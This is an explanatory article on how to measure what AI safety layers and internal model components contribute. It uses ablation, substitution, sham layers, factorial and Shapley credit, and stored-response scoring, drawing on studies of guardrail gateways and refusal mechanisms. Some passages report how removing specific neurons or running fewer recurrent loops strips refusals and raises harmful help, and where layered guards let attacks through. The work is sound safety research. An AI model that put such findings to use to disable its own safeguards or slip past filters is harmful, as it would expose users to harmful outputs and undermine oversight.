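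Those players followed artificial rules, and customers may be easier or harder to imitate, but a simulated customer who sounds realistic in ordinary chats may not react realistically to a refusal. The shop could compare simulated reactions with what real customers wrote after receiving the fixed message. These reactions matter because if a customer keeps asking until the chatbot answers, even a simple filter becomes a loop with no limit on retries.

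### Whether the total effect is enough

A manager could reasonably object that only the total effect matters, because customers receive what the whole system delivers and the shop has to decide whether to switch the guard on. Splitting that effect between the check and the instruction doesn't change the decision, and there are two correct ways to split it.

The objection is right when the decision is whether to switch a layer on or off. A fixed-candidate effect can't replace the total effect if the layer changes the candidates, as the loop that delivers 20% harm shows. But the total effect is little help in deciding what to repair. That loop has a total effect of zero, which could lead the shop to buy a better filter. The fixed-candidate effect shows that the existing filter already catches 90% of harmful drafts, so the first thing to fix is the rule that lets the system keep drafting. With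 Im's verifier, the retry rule may be fine, and the problem is the evidence. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (2019) recommends choosing an effect based on what the researcher wants to learn, and natural direct and indirect effects suit the question of how much of the total effect went through the mediator.

There is some evidence that locating a fault makes repairs more effective. Rashno and Zulkernine (2026), in *An Agentic Approach with Evidence-Grounded Verification for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning in Conversation*, built a system whose components watch, listen to and read short video clips and then combine their observations to name the speaker's emotion. When the system makes a mistake, automatic checks look for the component responsible, and a language model writes a correction for that component's prompt. These are the scores for the largest and smallest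 of the four models tested, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Repair | 38-billion-parameter model | 2-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 39.0 |
| One general reflection sent to every component | 58.7 | 38.2 |
| Specific corrections sent to every component | 60.0 | 39.6 |
| Specific corrections sent to the component at fault | 61.2 | 39.6 |

Targeting helped the larger model but made no difference to the smaller one. Each model wrote its own corrections, and Rashno and Zulkernine suggest that the smaller one is too weak to diagnose itself. The gains are small for a test of 480 clips, and the scores come without margins of error. The checks also trace faults through cited evidence rather than by comparing fixed candidates, so the result is stronger evidence that diagnosis helps than that any particular method of diagnosis does.

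Stored drafts also let a tester try a repair without running the agents again. Im's records include the drafts that the verifier rejected, so a tester could give the verifier a longer digest and count how many valid changes it now accepts. Testing whether the agents would then complete more orders would require new conversations, because an agent that no longer receives a false objection may act differently at every later step.

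## What counts as removing a layer, and how several layers share credit

In a system with several safety layers, one layer often determines what the next one receives. Suppose the shop checks each candidate in two stages. A fast filter blocks candidates that contain a phone number, passes those with no sign of personal data, and sends the doubtful ones to a slower review model. The customer receives a doubtful candidate if the review model approves it, and the fixed message if the model rejects it or fails to respond.

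To measure the review model by removing it, the shop must decide where the doubtful candidates go. If they go to customers (a fail-open design), leaks will probably rise. If customers get the fixed message instead (fail-closed), leaks will fall, and the review model will seem to have caused them.

### Deletion, substitution and sham layers

Deletion removes a stage along with the rules for what reaches it and what happens next. It shows what would happen without the stage, but it may also remove other parts that depend on that stage. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) reports an ablation that removed a ledger from the software around an AI agent, along with a gate and a checkpoint that depended on the ledger. The agent didn't fully adapt. Of its 95 final plans, 66 still had a section for reconciling the ledger, and 61 cited ledger entries that didn't exist.

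Substitution leaves the stage running but replaces all its verdicts with a constant. The routing stays the same, so running the system once with every verdict fixed to "block" and once with all of them fixed to "pass" shows how much the verdicts can affect what people receive.

A sham layer works like a placebo. It takes as long as the real layer and answers in the same format, but it doesn't examine the candidate. A sham is useful when a layer's presence alone might matter, for example because customers resend their message during the delay. Comparing the real layer with the sham isolates the effect of examining the candidate, and comparing the sham with no layer isolates the effect of the layer's presence. A sham can also block at random, like the random selection that Shi and Li compared with their gate.

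An experiment with *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a set of safety layers for small language models, used something close to a sham. The input check judged 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts in both arms, but in one arm the system only recorded the check's rejections without acting on them. In that arm, the system stopped 54.0% of harmful requests, compared with 81.5% in the other, while refusals of harmless ones barely changed. Because the check ran in both arms, the difference comes from enforcing its verdicts.

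### A gateway that gave two answers

In *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) compared these operations on BARBICAN, their research group's gateway between a language model and the outside tools it calls. Early stages compare each input with fixed patterns and known examples. A small neural classifier, the arbitrator, judges borderline inputs, and the gateway blocks almost everything still unresolved. The test set had 25,000 prompts, half of them malicious. Of the 7,453 that reached the arbitrator, 97% were malicious.

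| Change to the arbitration stage | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| Delete it and mark its inputs as allowed | 674 |
| Delete it and leave its inputs unresolved | 135 |
| Delete it and use the gateway's own fallback, which blocks its inputs | 12 |
| Fix its verdict to "malicious" | 12 |
| Fix its verdict to "benign" | 140 |
| Repair a fault in it | 55 |
| Replace it with a stronger classifier | 16 |

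The first row shows the result an ordinary ablation would give. With the arbitrator deleted, the software marked all 7,453 borderline inputs as allowed, so the rule that blocks unresolved inputs didn't apply to them. A later check blocked 6,767 of them, and the other 686 got through, compared with 12 when the arbitrator was in place. Of the 674 extra inputs that got through, 673 were attacks, so the arbitrator would seem to be responsible for 673 detections.

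Replacing the arbitrator's verdicts with a constant shows that they contributed almost nothing. When Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş fixed the verdict to "malicious", the gateway also blocked the 12 inputs that had got through before, all of them attacks. When they fixed it to "benign", the gateway released 152 inputs, and its strict release rules blocked the other 7,301. The arbitrator could therefore affect only those 152 decisions. All 152 inputs were attacks, so even a perfect classifier couldn't have done better than a constant verdict of "malicious".

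The last two rows of the table confirm this. The arbitrator had been reading garbled text because of a wrong software setting, and it distinguished attacks from harmless inputs worse than chance. Correcting the setting made it a useful classifier, but the gateway then caught 41 fewer attacks. The repaired arbitrator called more inputs benign, but the only ones the gateway released were attacks. The gateway released none of the 202 harmless inputs that the arbitrator correctly recognised. When the researchers moved the repaired arbitrator's classifier to an earlier stage, where it influenced which inputs were borderline, it changed 1,015 decisions, increased detections and reduced false alarms.

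Deletion and substitution don't always disagree this much. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also simulated a gateway using public classifiers. About half of its borderline inputs were malicious, and its release rules were looser. Fail-open deletion changed 2,253 decisions, while substituting the two constants changed 1,288 and 721. The arbitrator made hundreds more correct decisions than either constant, so substitution can also show that a stage is useful.

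BARBICAN behaves almost identically when given the same inputs in the same order, so chance doesn't explain these gaps. But the exact numbers probably don't carry over to other systems. The paper is a preprint about its authors' own gateway, and their group's software generated 82% of the prompts. The gateway caught 31% of attacks on independent prompts, compared with 81% on the main test. The routing problem could still affect any system whose stages pass doubtful cases along. In a sample of 19 layered defences, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found 16 that measured stages by removing or isolating them, none that tried a constant verdict, and only one that fully stated where a deleted stage's inputs went.

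### Two filters that catch the same leaks

Removing one layer at a time can mislead the shop even if it has defined exactly what "off" means. Suppose it has two output filters, A and B, which catch the same 90 of 100 harmful candidates. With both filters on, 10 leaks reach customers. Removing either filter alone changes nothing, because the other still catches the same 90. Removing both lets 90 more leaks through.

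Miss rates multiply only if the layers fail independently, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out. If the shop's two filters did, they would together let through only 1 leak in 100, because each misses 10% and 10% of 10% is 1%. But they miss the same 10 candidates, so the second adds nothing while the first is working. Filters trained on similar examples are likely to miss some of the same leaks. Similarly, removing a component from a neural network can understate that component's effect when other components compensate.

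The second filter may still be worth having as a backup. If A is out of service 1% of the time, B prevents an average of 0.9 leaks per 100 harmful candidates. An ablation in which A always works would not measure this benefit.

### Dividing the credit

Leave-one-out ablation starts with every layer on and removes one at a time. Add-one-in starts with every layer off and adds one at a time. A full factorial design tests every combination, which for two layers means neither, A alone, B alone, and both.

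The Shapley value turns the results of a full factorial into one number per layer. It comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (2026) describes it as the average contribution an item makes when added, across all possible orderings. For layer $i$ out of $k$ layers, it is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(k-|S|-1)!}{k!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

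The sum runs over every set $S$ of other layers, $|S|$ is the number of layers in the set, and $v(S)$ is the number of harmful outputs prevented when only those layers are on. Filter A prevents 90 leaks if the shop adds it first and none if the shop adds it second, so its Shapley value is 45. B's is also 45, and the two values add up to the full 90.

The ablation of *SAFESHIELD* on 400 harmful prompts gives real numbers for the same calculation. With both the input and output checks off, 66 prompts drew a harmful response. The count was 27 with only the output check on, 1 with only the input check on, and 1 with both on.

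| Method | Credit to filters A and B | Credit to *SAFESHIELD*'s input and output checks |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 and 0 | 26 and 0 |
| Add-one-in | 90 and 90 | 65 and 39 |
| Shapley value | 45 and 45 | 45.5 and 19.5 |

*SAFESHIELD* attributes the output check's zero to the test prompts, which mostly contain openly harmful requests that an input check can recognise. That is only part of the explanation, because the output check alone stops 39 harmful responses but adds nothing once the input check has stopped the same requests. Differences of a few prompts mean little here, because the underlying model alone gave 63 harmful responses and the system with both checks off gave 66.

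A common shortcut is to add layers in a fixed order and credit each with the improvement it brings. With the shop's two filters, this gives 90 to whichever comes first and 0 to the other. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) used this method on an AI research assistant. The share of cases it handled safely rose from 32.4% to 45.1% with a guard on the input, to 48.4% with another on the research plan, and to 53.7% with all the guards. The paper concludes that most of the gain comes from the input guard. But that guard was added first, so it got credit for any case a later guard would also have caught.

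The Shapley value avoids favouring one order, but it doesn't predict what happens when a layer is removed. If the shop cancelled filter A and kept B on, leaks would rise by 0, not by the 45 that the Shapley value credits to A. Leave-one-out gives the right answer for that decision. To decide whether to cancel both filters, the shop needs the factorial result with both off.

### The cost of testing many layers

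Leave-one-out and add-one-in each need one more configuration than there are layers, whereas a full factorial doubles with each added layer. *NRT-Bench* (2026), a test of AI operators in simulated control rooms, has ten guardrail layers, so leave-one-out would take 11 configurations and a full factorial 1,024.

A factorial needs fewer runs than this suggests, because each run provides information about every layer. With four layers and 200 runs in each of the 16 configurations, the factorial takes 3,200 runs, and every layer is on in 1,600 of them and off in the other 1,600. Leave-one-out would need 8,000 runs to have 1,600 in each of its five configurations. However, the factorial averages each layer's effect over all settings of the other layers, including many the shop would never use. Measuring how much one layer's effect depends on another takes about four times as many runs for the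 same precision.

Testers can also run only part of a factorial. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tested four parts of a coding agent in 8 of the 16 combinations: all off, all on, and the six with exactly two parts on. This design separates each part's average effect from the interactions between pairs, but it can't fully separate those interactions from each other. It also leaves out every combination with three parts on, which for safety layers would be the leave-one-out results. The researchers expected one of these combinations to work best, so they had to test it as well.

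If every layer is a filter that only passes or blocks a finished candidate, the full factorial takes little compute once the candidates are stored. The shop can run each of ten filters once on every candidate, including those another filter has blocked, and work out the results for all 1,024 combinations from the recorded verdicts. This doesn't work if removing one layer changes what another receives or how it behaves, which is why Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş reran the whole gateway for each change.

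Even a complete factorial measures the layers only in combination with a particular model. In *NRT-Bench*, whether the guardrails helped or hurt depended on which model was operating the control room. With GPT-5.4 mini, turning on all ten guardrails lowered the rate of successful attacks by 16.7 percentage points in one setting and 11.1 in another.

Ludvig combined a factorial design with a sham in *Factorial Ablation for Causal Isolation of Runtime Alignment Mechanisms in Autonomous AI*. The experiment varied the type of safety gate, the state of a ledger, and a component called a temptation generator. The original design had 12 combinations, and adding a sham gate brought the total to 16. Across 11,700 trials, Ludvig found that the gate was by far the most important factor. Its partial eta squared was 0.924, meaning it accounted for 92.4% of the variation left after setting aside the other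 factors. The paper is on the repository Zenodo, and its record shows no peer review.

That number measures how much of the variation in these trials the gate explains, not how much harm the gate prevents, so it would be different in a noisier test. It also doesn't separate the effect of the gate's judgment from the effect of having a gate at all, a distinction that requires comparing outcomes between the real gate and the sham.

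### Counting blocks by stage

Many systems log which layer blocked what, but these counts can misstate each layer's contribution. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) gives enough detail to show the problem. Jev is a model that returns a probability for a yes-or-no judgment. The researchers used it to check the prompts and responses of a small language model, which could also refuse requests itself. They used the same stored responses in every configuration, as in a fixed-candidate comparison.

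In the tiered version, Jev blocks the prompts it considers most dangerous, lets the safest ones through, and checks the model's response to those in between. These are the outcomes for 720 prompts labelled harmful:

| Outcome | No filter | Input check only | Tiered checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked at input | 0 | 698 | 661 |
| Refused by the model | 193 | 5 | 12 |
| Blocked at output | 0 | 0 | 7 |
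| Answered | 527 | 17 | 40 |

With the input check alone, the log shows 698 blocks, but the number of answers falls by only 510 because the model would have refused the other 188 prompts itself. The model's own refusals drop from 193 to 5 because the check now blocks those 188 prompts first.

In the tiered version, the input check blocked 661 prompts and the output check blocked 7 responses, but these counts aren't a fair comparison of the two checks because the output check received only 36 responses to harmful prompts. Of the 661 prompts blocked at input, the model would have refused 181 and answered 480. The output check might have blocked nearly all of those 480 answers or very few. Cognetti and Krishnamachari also ran Jev on those answers but don't report how many it would have blocked. Reporting that number would show how much the two checks overlap and would require no new runs.

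Removing the output check raises the number of harmful prompts answered from 40 to 47 and lowers the number of harmless prompts refused from 10 to 4, out of 250. "Answered" means only that the response reached the user and didn't match a list of refusal phrases. One of the researchers read 40 of the answers given without any filter and found that 6 were safe.

This comparison keeps the input check's settings fixed, but a company that dropped the output check would probably adjust them. Cognetti and Krishnamachari found a setting at which the input check alone refused 4.0% of harmless prompts, the same as the tiered version. At that setting, it let through 4.6% of harmful prompts, compared with 5.6% for the tiered version. When they retuned the tiered version too, it let through 3.9%. When they chose settings on 60% of the prompts and tested them on the rest, the two designs did equally well.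 The output check's value therefore depends on whether removing it means leaving the rest of the system unchanged or retuning what remains.

### Only all on and all off

Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, planned single-layer ablations but left them for future work. Their system lets a language model carry out tasks in a company's software. Separate switches control three safety layers: a filter that hides actions the user isn't allowed to take, a check for missing or invalid details, and a step that asks the user to confirm important actions. Behind these layers, the company's software has its own authorisation checks, which the switches don't affect.

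The researchers ran 25 scenarios once with all three layers on and once with all three off. With the layers on, the system completed 23 tasks and took no unsafe actions. With them off, it completed 17 and took two unsafe actions, both on the wrong customer record. Two pairs of runs that differ in safety are far too few for a significant result on McNemar's test. Sohail and Haider argue that fixed rules don't need repeated trials because their results never change. That is reasonable for the permission filter, but not for a language model's choice of customer, which can vary between runs.

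The log shows the same redundancy as the shop's two filters. With all the layers on, the permission filter caught three forbidden actions and the software's authorisation check caught none. With the layers off, the authorisation check caught three. Anyone who looked only at the full system's log might have removed the authorisation check as useless.

The planned ablations would turn off one layer at a time. Together with the two configurations already tested, they would cover five of the eight combinations, leaving out the three with exactly two layers off. The plan gives two different scopes for these tests. In one place, every ablation covers all the safety-critical scenarios, three times each. In another, each covers only the kind of scenario its layer is meant for (forbidden actions, incomplete details or tasks with several steps). The broader scope is much better, because both unsafe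 actions happened in scenarios with ambiguous customer names, which the narrower scope would leave out.

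## Ablating components inside the model

A language model can refuse a harmful request without any outside layer, as the small model in the Jev experiment sometimes did. Researchers look for the parts of the neural network that this behaviour depends on by ablating a component and comparing the model with and without it. The component may be a neuron, an attention head (a unit that carries information from one token to another) or a direction (a fixed weighted combination of many neurons' values). As with outside layers, the result depends on how researchers switch the component off and how they account for random output in the comparison.

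### What replaces the component's value

Each component passes a number or a list of numbers, called its activation, to the rest of the network. The network can't run without this value, so researchers have to replace it with another one. Let $A(x)$ be the component's activation on input $x$, and let $M_A(x,a)$ be the model's output on $x$ when the activation is replaced with $a$.

| Method | Output of the ablated model |
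|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $M_A(x,\,0)$ |
| Mean ablation | $M_A(x,\,\mathbb{E}[A(X')])$ |
| Resample ablation | $M_A(x,\,A(X'))$ |
| Optimal ablation | $M_A(x,\,a^*)$ |

Here $X'$ is another input, picked at random from the same set of prompts. Resample ablation therefore borrows an activation from a different input, and has nothing to do with running the generator again. The constant $a^*$ is the one that does the least damage:

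$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(M_A(X,a),\,M(X))\big]$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the ablated model's predictions are from the intact model's predictions, $M(X)$. Because no formula gives $a^*$ directly, Li and Janson (2024), who proposed the method in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, start from the mean and adjust it in small steps to reduce the loss.

Suppose a component's activation is 6 on requests the model should refuse and 4 on harmless ones, and that both kinds of request are equally common. Suppose also that the rest of the network turns an activation $a$ into a refusal with probability $1/(1+e^{-2(a-5)})$. The last column gives the average loss, measured as the KL divergence from the intact model's probabilities.

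| Replacement | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 12% | 0 |
| Zero | 0% | 0% | 4.63 |
| Another input's value | 50% | 50% | 0.76 |
| Mean (5) | 50% | 50% | 0.33 |
| Best constant (also 5) | 50% | 50% | 0.33 |

All the replacements remove the same information, because none of them depends on the request. But zero ablation makes the component look 14 times as important as mean ablation does. The component never outputs zero in normal use, and the rest of the network responds to a zero as it would to an extremely harmless request. A value borrowed from another input is right half the time and misleading the other half. Li and Janson call the loss of information "deletion" and the insertion of false information "spoofing".

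They argue that a measure of importance should count deletion and as little spoofing as possible. Optimal ablation has the lowest loss of any method whose replacement doesn't depend on the input. A random replacement can't do better, because its loss is the average loss of the constants it might pick, which is never lower than the loss of the best constant.

Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, an old and very small model, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should continue with "John". For the median component, optimal ablation caused 33.0% as much loss as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. They conclude that spoofing caused most of the damage that the older methods measured.

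The choice also changes which components look most important. Where possible, researchers can take the replacement activation from a prompt that differs only in the relevant detail, such as the names. Li and Janson consider this the best of the earlier methods, but it requires a suitable matching prompt for every original. Optimal ablation ranked the components in much the same order as this method (a rank correlation of 0.907), while zero ablation agreed with it less well (0.590).

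Optimal ablation measures how well the model could do without the component's information. The best constant depends on the prompts used to find it, so the effect should be measured on new prompts. A report of the effect needs to state which replacement was used, for the same reason that a test of BARBICAN's arbitrator has to state where its inputs went.

### Scoring a stored response

Researchers can take the random draw out of the comparison by scoring a stored response. They run the same prompt and response through the intact and the ablated network, and at every position they read off the probability of the token that comes next in the stored text. The log-probability of a response $y$ is the sum over its tokens:

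$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x,\, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

This is the internal counterpart of a fixed-candidate comparison. Neither arm samples, so sampling randomness can't create a difference between them. The token-by-token differences show where in the response the component matters.

*Successor Heads* used stored text to find out what one attention head does in ordinary writing. The study applied mean ablation to the head on 128 passages of 512 tokens each and looked for tokens that became harder to predict. The head was known for continuing sequences, such as "15" after "14". Tokens that continued a sequence accounted for 38% of the loss that the head prevented. The rest included acronyms, which the study hadn't set out to find.

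Scoring can also reveal effects that generation at temperature 0 hides. For example, if the first token decides whether a model refuses or answers a request, generation at temperature 0 could hide that ablating a component lowers the probability of refusal from 0.95 to 0.80.

| Measurement | Intact | Ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply at temperature 0 | Refusal | Refusal | None |
| Refusals among sampled replies | 95% | 80% | −15 points |
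| Log-probability of the refusal token | −0.05 | −0.22 | −0.17 |
| Log-probability of the answer token | −3.00 | −1.61 | +1.39 |

As with the shop's filter, a test at temperature 0 shows no effect, but in sampled replies, refusals fall by 15 points and answers become four times as common. On a different prompt, the same test can exaggerate the effect. If the refusal probability falls from 0.55 to 0.45, sampled refusals drop by 10 points, but the reply at temperature 0 changes from a refusal to an answer.

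The same ablation appears to have a small effect if the stored response is a refusal and a large one if it is an answer, so researchers should report which text they scored. Averaging over tokens can also hide the effect. In a 40-token refusal where only the first token's probability changes, the average change is 0.004 per token.

The main weakness of scoring is that it misses the text the ablated model would write instead. Suppose the intact model opens with "I'm sorry" 90% of the time and "I can't" 5% of the time, and ablation changes those rates to 20% and 75%. A stored refusal that begins "I'm sorry" becomes much less likely, even though the model refuses just as often. Like a safety instruction, an internal component affects what the model writes, and this is part of its total effect.

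In *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) found that scoring fixed sentences and letting the model write its own replies can give very different results. Recurrent-depth models pass their internal state through the same block of weights several times. An operator can save money by running fewer of these loops, which amounts to ablating the later part of the computation. The researchers measured the probability the model gave to two fixed sentences after each harmful prompt, one that begins to comply and one that refuses. At full depth, Ouro-1.4B gave the complying sentence the higher probability on 89.5% of prompts, but it refused 88.7% of harmful prompts when it wrote its own replies.

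Azizi and colleagues therefore use the scores only to compare depths, but even then the scores can differ from what the generated responses show. On Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, cutting the number of loops from four to one raised the share of harmful prompts that received real help from 3.5% to 34.4%, while the scores showed no clear change specific to harmful prompts. On two other models, both the scores and the generated responses showed a loss of safety.

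In principle, researchers can still estimate the total effect from stored responses by weighting each one by its probability under the ablated model divided by its probability under the intact model. In the example above, 95 refusals at a weight of 0.80/0.95 count as 80, and 5 answers at a weight of 4 count as 20. But these ratios multiply across tokens, so when responses are long, a few of them can get nearly all the weight. The method also can't count responses that the intact model would never write.

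Otherwise the ablated model has to generate its own replies, many for each prompt. Using the same Gumbel noise in every arm can reduce the variation between arms, and sampling continuations from a fixed prefix can show what the ablated model does partway through a reply.

### General damage and random controls

Ablation can reduce refusals simply by damaging the network. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, tested for this with a random control. They applied zero ablation to a small set of neurons that they had linked to refusal, then to a random set with the same number of neurons in each part of the network. These are the results on 159 harmful prompts:

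| Model | Outcome | Intact | Chosen neurons off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Refusals | 55% | 0% | 38% |
| | Harmful replies | 48% | 91% | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Refusals | 61% | 1% | 23% |
| | Harmful replies | 33% | 89% | 64% |
| Mistral 7B | Refusals | 36% | 1% | 42% |
| | Harmful replies | 42% | 88% | 35% |

In Qwen, ablating the random set of neurons lowered the refusal rate by 38 points, and ablating the chosen set lowered it by 60. Without the random set as a control, the researchers could have credited the entire 60-point drop to the chosen neurons, although general damage to the model may explain much of it. Ablating the chosen neurons had a larger effect than ablating random ones in every model.

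The results for Llama show why refusals alone are a poor measure of safety. Ablating the random set cut refusals by 18 points but hardly increased harmful replies. Some of the lost refusals may have become vague or garbled text. A reply can also count as both a refusal and harmful, because the refusal classifier reads only the first 150 characters and a separate model judges harm. At least 6 of the intact Llama's 159 replies counted as both.

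Each model had only one random set, and the effects ranged from a 38-point fall in refusals to a 6-point rise, so one set is weak evidence of the typical effect of removing random neurons. With 19 random sets, a chosen set with no special role would have a 1 in 20 chance of showing the largest effect. Even then, the random neurons might be less active than the chosen ones, so that removing them disturbs the network less. A stricter test would match the sets on how much their removal harms performance on ordinary tasks.

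Yu and colleagues also ran their ablation code with no neurons selected, and the output was identical to the intact model's. This simple check shows that the code itself does not change the output.

A random control is just as useful when researchers add something to the network. Azizi and colleagues measured the refusal gap, which is the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones. In a model running at one loop, adding a direction associated with refusal raised the gap from −0.17 to 0.22. Adding a random direction of the same length raised it to −0.05, an increase nearly a third as large. On these numbers, only about two thirds of the change is specific to the refusal direction, although they conclude that the change is specific to it.

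### Running both arms through the same code

Reaching a model's internal values often requires different software from the kind that normally runs it, and the software can change the output. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) encountered this in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, a study of how models give a correct answer and then drop it because the user objects. With the same weights, Llama 3.1 8B produced repetitive text in 13% of conversations on their ablation software and in under 1% on the standard software. If they had run the ablated model on the ablation software and the intact model on the standard software, this difference would have looked like an effect of the ablation.

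Running both arms through the ablation software avoided the problem, and each arm then had 94 repetitive conversations. Numerical precision can create a similar difference, since changing from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers altered about one label in ten. Using the same code and precision in both arms keeps the comparison fair, but Llama still behaved differently in these tests than in ordinary use.

The ablation removed one direction from the model's internal state. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of conversations in which the model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one fell from 17.8% to 13.0%, a difference of −4.8 points (95% interval −8.3 to −1.2). Several conversations used the same question, so the bootstrap resampled whole questions. The ablation also affected the model's first answers. The comparison includes only questions the model first answered correctly both with and without the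 ablation, so it misses cases where the ablation made a correct first answer wrong.

Aamir and Bin Adil ran a negative control on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, ablating a direction that had predicted capitulation too poorly to pass their test. The change was −2.1 points, with an interval of −5.9 to +2.1. They read this as no effect, but the interval includes the −4.8-point change found in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, so the control doesn't rule out an effect that large. The Llama 3.1 8B result does rule it out for that model, with a change of +1.4 points and an interval of −2.0 to +4.8. Removing random directions from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen would test more directly for general damage.

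### Broken text and sampled decoding

An ablated model may write text that is on topic but useless, and a judge can mistake it for harmful help because it contains no refusal. Azizi and colleagues therefore scored only coherent answers. They dropped an answer if more than 25% of its three-word sequences repeated earlier ones, or more than 2% of its adjacent word pairs were the same word twice. At full depth, this filter kept 92–100% of answers.

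The filter made almost no difference to the clearest result, because 99% of Ouro-1.4B-Thinking's answers to harmful prompts were coherent when it ran two of its four loops. The share of those answers that gave real help rose from 3.8% with all four loops to 20.5% with two, while accuracy on school maths problems fell only from 77.5% to 69.2%.

When many answers are broken, filtering them out creates a selection problem, because the arms no longer cover the same prompts and the prompts that remain may be unusual. With Huginn-0125 at two of 32 loops, only 42 of 260 answers passed the filter, and the measured rate of harmful help rose from 38% before filtering to 90% after. Azizi and colleagues base their main claims on settings where at least 85% of answers pass, and they also report the unfiltered rates.

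Simple word counts also miss some broken models. When the researchers kept only a quarter of the layers in Qwen3-1.7B, a model without loops, the model solved none of 120 maths problems. The filter still kept 82% of its answers to harmful prompts. The scoring also labelled 99% of its coherent answers to harmless prompts as refusals, so a test with only harmful prompts would have made the broken model look very safe.

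Azizi and colleagues ran their main experiments at temperature 0 and repeated the sweep over loop counts on two models at temperature 0.7, with three seeds. Safety still fell as they removed loops. For Ouro-1.4B-Thinking at one loop, the refusal gap averaged 0.03, compared with 0.13 at temperature 0, and they conclude that their main results are conservative. That holds for the refusal gap but not for harmful help, which was 33% with sampling and 62% at temperature 0. Sampling may produce less repetition, in which case the filter would keep a different set of answers.

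### Apparent self-repair

When researchers ablate a component, other components sometimes seem to compensate, an effect called self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that much of this apparent repair isn't a response to damage.

Suppose component C adds 5 points to the model's preference for the right answer, and component R subtracts an amount proportional to C's signal, here 2 points. Together they add 3. Without C's signal, R subtracts nothing, so the preference falls by 3 points instead of 5. R follows the same rule before and after, although its change from −2 to 0 looks like compensation for the loss of C. Ahmad and colleagues call a component like R a counterweight.

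A single ablation can't distinguish a counterweight from a real backup that switches on after damage. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal gradually. They paired true statements with false ones that differed only in the fact asserted. If a component's activation is $a(x)$ on one statement and $a(x')$ on its partner, then replacing it with a value $v$ gives the dose

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}, \qquad m=\frac{a(x)+a(x')}{2}, \qquad \Delta=a(x')-a(x)$$

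A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 puts it midway between its values on the two statements, and −1 gives it its value on the opposite statement. If the activation is 6 on the original statement and 2 on the opposite one, zero ablation has a dose of −2, so it removes the signal and also pushes the component well past its value on the opposite statement.

The dose in mean ablation is near 0 on average, but it can be far from 0 for individual pairs. If the overall mean is 4.4, the dose for this pair is 0.2. For a pair with activations of 4.1 and 3.9, the same mean gives a dose of 4 because the two values are close together. The dose in resample ablation depends on which other input supplies the activation. Two studies of the same component can find different amounts of self-repair because they applied different doses.

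On this account, a downstream component's contribution to the answer is a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here "own" is the part of a component's contribution that doesn't depend on the ablated component. A counterweight has a negative slope $\gamma$, so its contribution rises as the signal falls. In the example, R's own contribution is 0 and its slope is −2. A real backup's contribution would instead stay flat until the signal fell far enough, and then rise.

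Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, they varied one or two neurons that carried more than half of the preference for the right answer. They fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then checked them at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained 65–91% of the variation at these new doses, depending on the model. Of 81 downstream components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights.

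This is good evidence that standing counterweights exist, but it doesn't show that they explain all self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues picked components whose weights were linked to words about truth and falsity, so counterweights may be less common among other components. In GPT-2 small, only seven of the ten attention heads that the intervention could reach followed the law. The main tests all measured a single true-or-false token, and the researchers leave open whether the pattern holds when a model writes whole replies.

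The total effect of an ablation is the same whether a backup or a counterweight compensates, because the compensation is part of how the ablated model behaves. The cause matters when researchers use the result to judge how much a component normally contributes. In the example, C supplies 5 points, but removing it causes a drop of only 3. Ablating C and R separately and then together would show how they interact, as with two filters that catch the same leaks.

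## What these methods can show about deployed systems

Testing a safety layer is harder in a live system than in a lab because real people receive whatever the test lets through. If the shop turned off its filter for a week to measure its effect, some customers would receive their neighbours' phone numbers.

A researcher outside the shop who chats with the bot sees the fixed message but not the candidate that the filter blocked, so they can't tell whether the filter stopped a leak or raised a false alarm. The shop may have the same problem if it rents the filter from a provider that deletes blocked text. Unannounced model updates make one month's results hard to compare with the next month's, and customers often rephrase their request after a block. The worst harms are so rare that a few thousand test conversations will probably contain none.

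### Auditing what customers received

Suppose the chatbot writes 1,000,000 responses in a month and the filter blocks 2,000 of them. Staff read all 2,000 and find that 1,800 really contained a leak. They also read 5,000 responses picked at random from the 998,000 that customers received, and find 2 leaks. At that rate, customers received about 399 leaks in all, and the estimated share of leaks that the filter caught is

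$$\frac{1{,}800}{1{,}800 + 998{,}000 \times \frac{2}{5{,}000}} \approx 82\%$$

This estimate is rough because it rests on only two leaks. The exact 95% confidence interval for the leak rate among delivered responses runs from about 0.005% to 0.14%. That range corresponds to between 48 and 1,440 missed leaks, which would mean the filter caught between 56% and 97% of all leaks.

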